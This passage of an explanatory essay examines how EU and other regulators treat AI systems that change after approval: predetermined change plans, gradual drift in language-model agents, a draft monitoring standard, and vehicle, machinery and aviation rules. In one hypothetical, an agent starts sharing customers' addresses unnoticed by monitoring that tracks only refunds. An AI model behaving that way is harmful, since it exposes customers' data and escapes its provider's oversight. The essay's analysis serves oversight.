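A harder case is a category that the provider can describe but not yet name. The plan in the FDA's skin-lesion example covers phones that do not exist yet, provided that their cameras meet a minimum standard. A feeding-tube plan could likewise cover new tube designs. The provider would know what the tubes are for, how hospitals should respond to them and how to test the model on them.

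A plan to add "whatever the model finds" would provide none of this information. It would not determine how the system's performance will change, and nobody could write an acceptance test for a group whose meaning is unknown. Such a plan does not qualify for the exception on the most natural reading of Article 43(4), though no provision explicitly settles the question. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how much detail a provider must give about predetermined changes.

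An unforeseen category is also not automatically a substantial modification. If the software groups unusual X-rays in a log without affecting any output, the system may still comply with the Act and serve the same purpose. It may no longer comply if the new category takes X-rays from an approved one, as the cargo-cycle category took some bicycles. Losing X-rays of misplaced tubes in this way would lower the software's sensitivity, possibly below the level the provider declared in the first assessment.

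### When an agent changes gradually

Language-model agents make the definition harder to apply, because they can change through many small steps instead of one update. An agent may store memories, start using its tools differently or adopt a new strategy while its weights stay the same. Nannini and colleagues argue that EU product law is poorly suited to this kind of change.

They trace the problem to the Commission's *Blue Guide*, which explains how EU product rules work. Under the guide, a software change makes a product legally new if it meets three conditions:

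1. The change alters the product's original functions, type or performance in a way that the first risk assessment did not anticipate.
2. It creates a different hazard or increases the risk.
3. Somebody makes the changed product available or puts it into service.

The person who carries out the modification then takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. This rule works when a company installs new firmware. But when an agent has changed gradually over thousands of conversations, no single change may be large enough to meet the first two conditions. It is also unclear whether the third applies, since the same copy has been in service throughout. And no person carried out the modification, unless the law treats the provider or the user as responsible for it. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

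They conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot meet the Act's requirements or be placed on the EU market. They describe this as the current legal position, although in their April 2026 paper they expected enforcement of the high-risk rules to begin that August. Their reasoning is stronger than their claim about timing, because a provider that cannot tell whether an agent still behaves as it did when assessed has no good basis for claiming that the assessment still applies.

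The main difficulty is that a language model's outputs vary even when nothing in the system has changed. Suppose an agent approved 20 of 500 refund requests in its assessment and approves 30 of 500 similar ones this month. The difference could easily be chance, or it could come from something the agent stored in its memory. To tell which, the provider needs to have saved the original memory, tools and instructions, so that it can run the old and new versions many times on the same requests and compare the results.

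#### The draft quality-management standard

*prEN 18286* is a draft European standard for the quality-management system that the AI Act requires of providers of high-risk AI. It concerns how a company manages its product, including how it monitors the product after sale, and does not set an accuracy score for the model. Nannini and colleagues combine its monitoring requirement with the Act's rules on logging, accuracy and risk management to suggest a minimum procedure for agents:

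1. Save the agent's tools, memory and rules at regular intervals.
2. Compare its behaviour with the results from the first assessment.
3. Start a reassessment automatically if the difference exceeds a set limit.
4. Follow a written procedure to decide whether the change is a substantial modification.

This would give the provider a point at which to stop and check, which it otherwise lacks when the system drifts gradually. The provider still has to choose which behaviours to measure and what limits to set. If it measures only refunds, it will not notice that the agent has started sharing customers' addresses. The procedure also doesn't make an unforeseen change a planned one.

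The draft completed its public consultation in January 2026. Following it does not yet create a legal presumption that a product meets the corresponding parts of the law. That presumption begins only after the EU has confirmed the final standard in its *Official Journal*. Nannini and colleagues also warn that the planned AI standards do not cover three of the main risks of agents: memory that builds up across sessions, tools that an agent discovers during use, and delegation to other agents.

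### Aircraft, machinery and road vehicles

Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars and aircraft that the EU approves under separate vehicle and aviation laws. The exception for systems that keep learning would therefore not cover the road camera, and its manufacturer has to consult the vehicle rules instead.

*UN Regulation No. 156*, which took effect in 2021, covers software updates in vehicles. A manufacturer needs a certified management system for updates, and each certificate lasts at most three years. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must determine whether it affects any type-approved system, such as automatic braking. If it does, the manufacturer has to go to the approval authority, which can extend the approval or require further tests. An identification number linked to the approval lets inspectors check which software a car is running.

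The regulation defines a software update as a package used to upgrade software to a new version. This covers a file that the manufacturer sends to the car, but not obviously a prototype that the camera writes for itself while driving, so nothing in this process would make the manufacturer assess the new prototype before the camera uses it. However, that gap does not permit the camera to learn. If the car's braking changes, the car may no longer match the type that the authority approved, and its software number would not show this.

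The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that can change through machine learning. If such a system performs a safety function, an independent body must take part in the conformity assessment. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the way the manufacturer intended.

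The regulation also requires the manufacturer to define the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. A machine's learning may not alter settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, and the machine may not act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct the machine at any time. A warehouse robot could therefore learn a faster route inside its permitted area, but it could not learn to move closer to people if that would endanger them.

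Aviation authorities are more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that learn offline and are frozen when the agency approves them, but it provides no method for approving one that learns in flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation, because the two need different safety methods. The roadmap sets out planned work, so it does not permit manufacturers to install learning systems.

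### The case for strict freezing

Some medical regulators still require a model to stay fixed while it is in use. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains that China's medical regulator, the NMPA, does not allow adaptive learning in devices while doctors use them. The algorithm must always give the same result for the same input. According to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*, Japan's regulator also tends to approve locked versions.

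Freezing keeps the model in use identical to the one that was tested. Every hospital also has the same version, so a hospital that finds a fault can warn the others. When something goes wrong, investigators can run the same image again and get the same answer. The experiments described earlier also support freezing, because models that trained on their own predictions sometimes lost accuracy on categories they had learned before release.

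A manufacturer can still release new versions of a frozen model. In China, a change to the algorithm normally counts as major and needs a new review. Retraining on new data counts as major if it makes a statistically significant difference to performance. Otherwise, the manufacturer can handle the change through its own quality system.

If the manufacturer can choose the size of the test, that second rule makes it easier to avoid a review by choosing a small one. Suppose retraining lowers accuracy from 90% to 87%. With 200 test cases for each version, the difference is not statistically significant, so the change would count as minor. With 2,000 cases for each, it would be significant and count as major. In the FDA's patient-monitor example, by contrast, a small test makes it harder to release an update. The regulator can fix that second rule by setting a minimum test size.

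### The case that freezing leaves known faults in service

A fixed model cannot correct a fault that appears after approval. *A decade of review in global regulation and research* argues that locking a model provides certainty but loses some of the advantages of AI, and that a lengthy new application delays corrections. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* points out that the EU's medical device rules contain no explicit procedure for algorithms that learn after sale, which may lead manufacturers to freeze their models even when an update would help patients.

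*AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in accuracy, because manufacturers do not have to report it. A model can therefore keep its approval while new scanners or different patients slowly make it less accurate.

AI devices cleared in 2025 waited an average of 150 days for the FDA's decision, according to Innolitics. If hospitals used the feeding-tube software on 1,000 X-rays a day, and an improved version would flag one more misplaced tube among them, a 150-day wait would leave about 150 misplaced tubes in the ordinary queue, where a radiologist would find them later. The average covers first clearances as well as changes, and the FDA has a separate "special" route for some changes to a manufacturer's own device. Innolitics counted 12 special clearances in the second quarter of 2026, including some for changes to a model's outputs or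 patient groups.

A bad update can do the same harm faster. If one passed its tests but then missed five more tubes a day, it would also leave 150 in the ordinary queue, in only 30 days. The argument for faster updates therefore depends on good tests before release and on someone noticing a fault soon afterwards.

Most of the delay comes from reviewing each new version, not from freezing the model between versions. Under an authorised plan, a manufacturer can make foreseeable improvements without repeating the review, while the device in the hospital stays fixed until a replacement passes its tests. The plan helps much less with an unforeseen fault, because the correction may fall outside it. For the road camera, a manufacturer could prepare for new shapes of bicycle. If the new object is unexpected, the manufacturer still has to name it, choose a response and seek a new approval, and the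 car has to treat it as unknown in the meantime.
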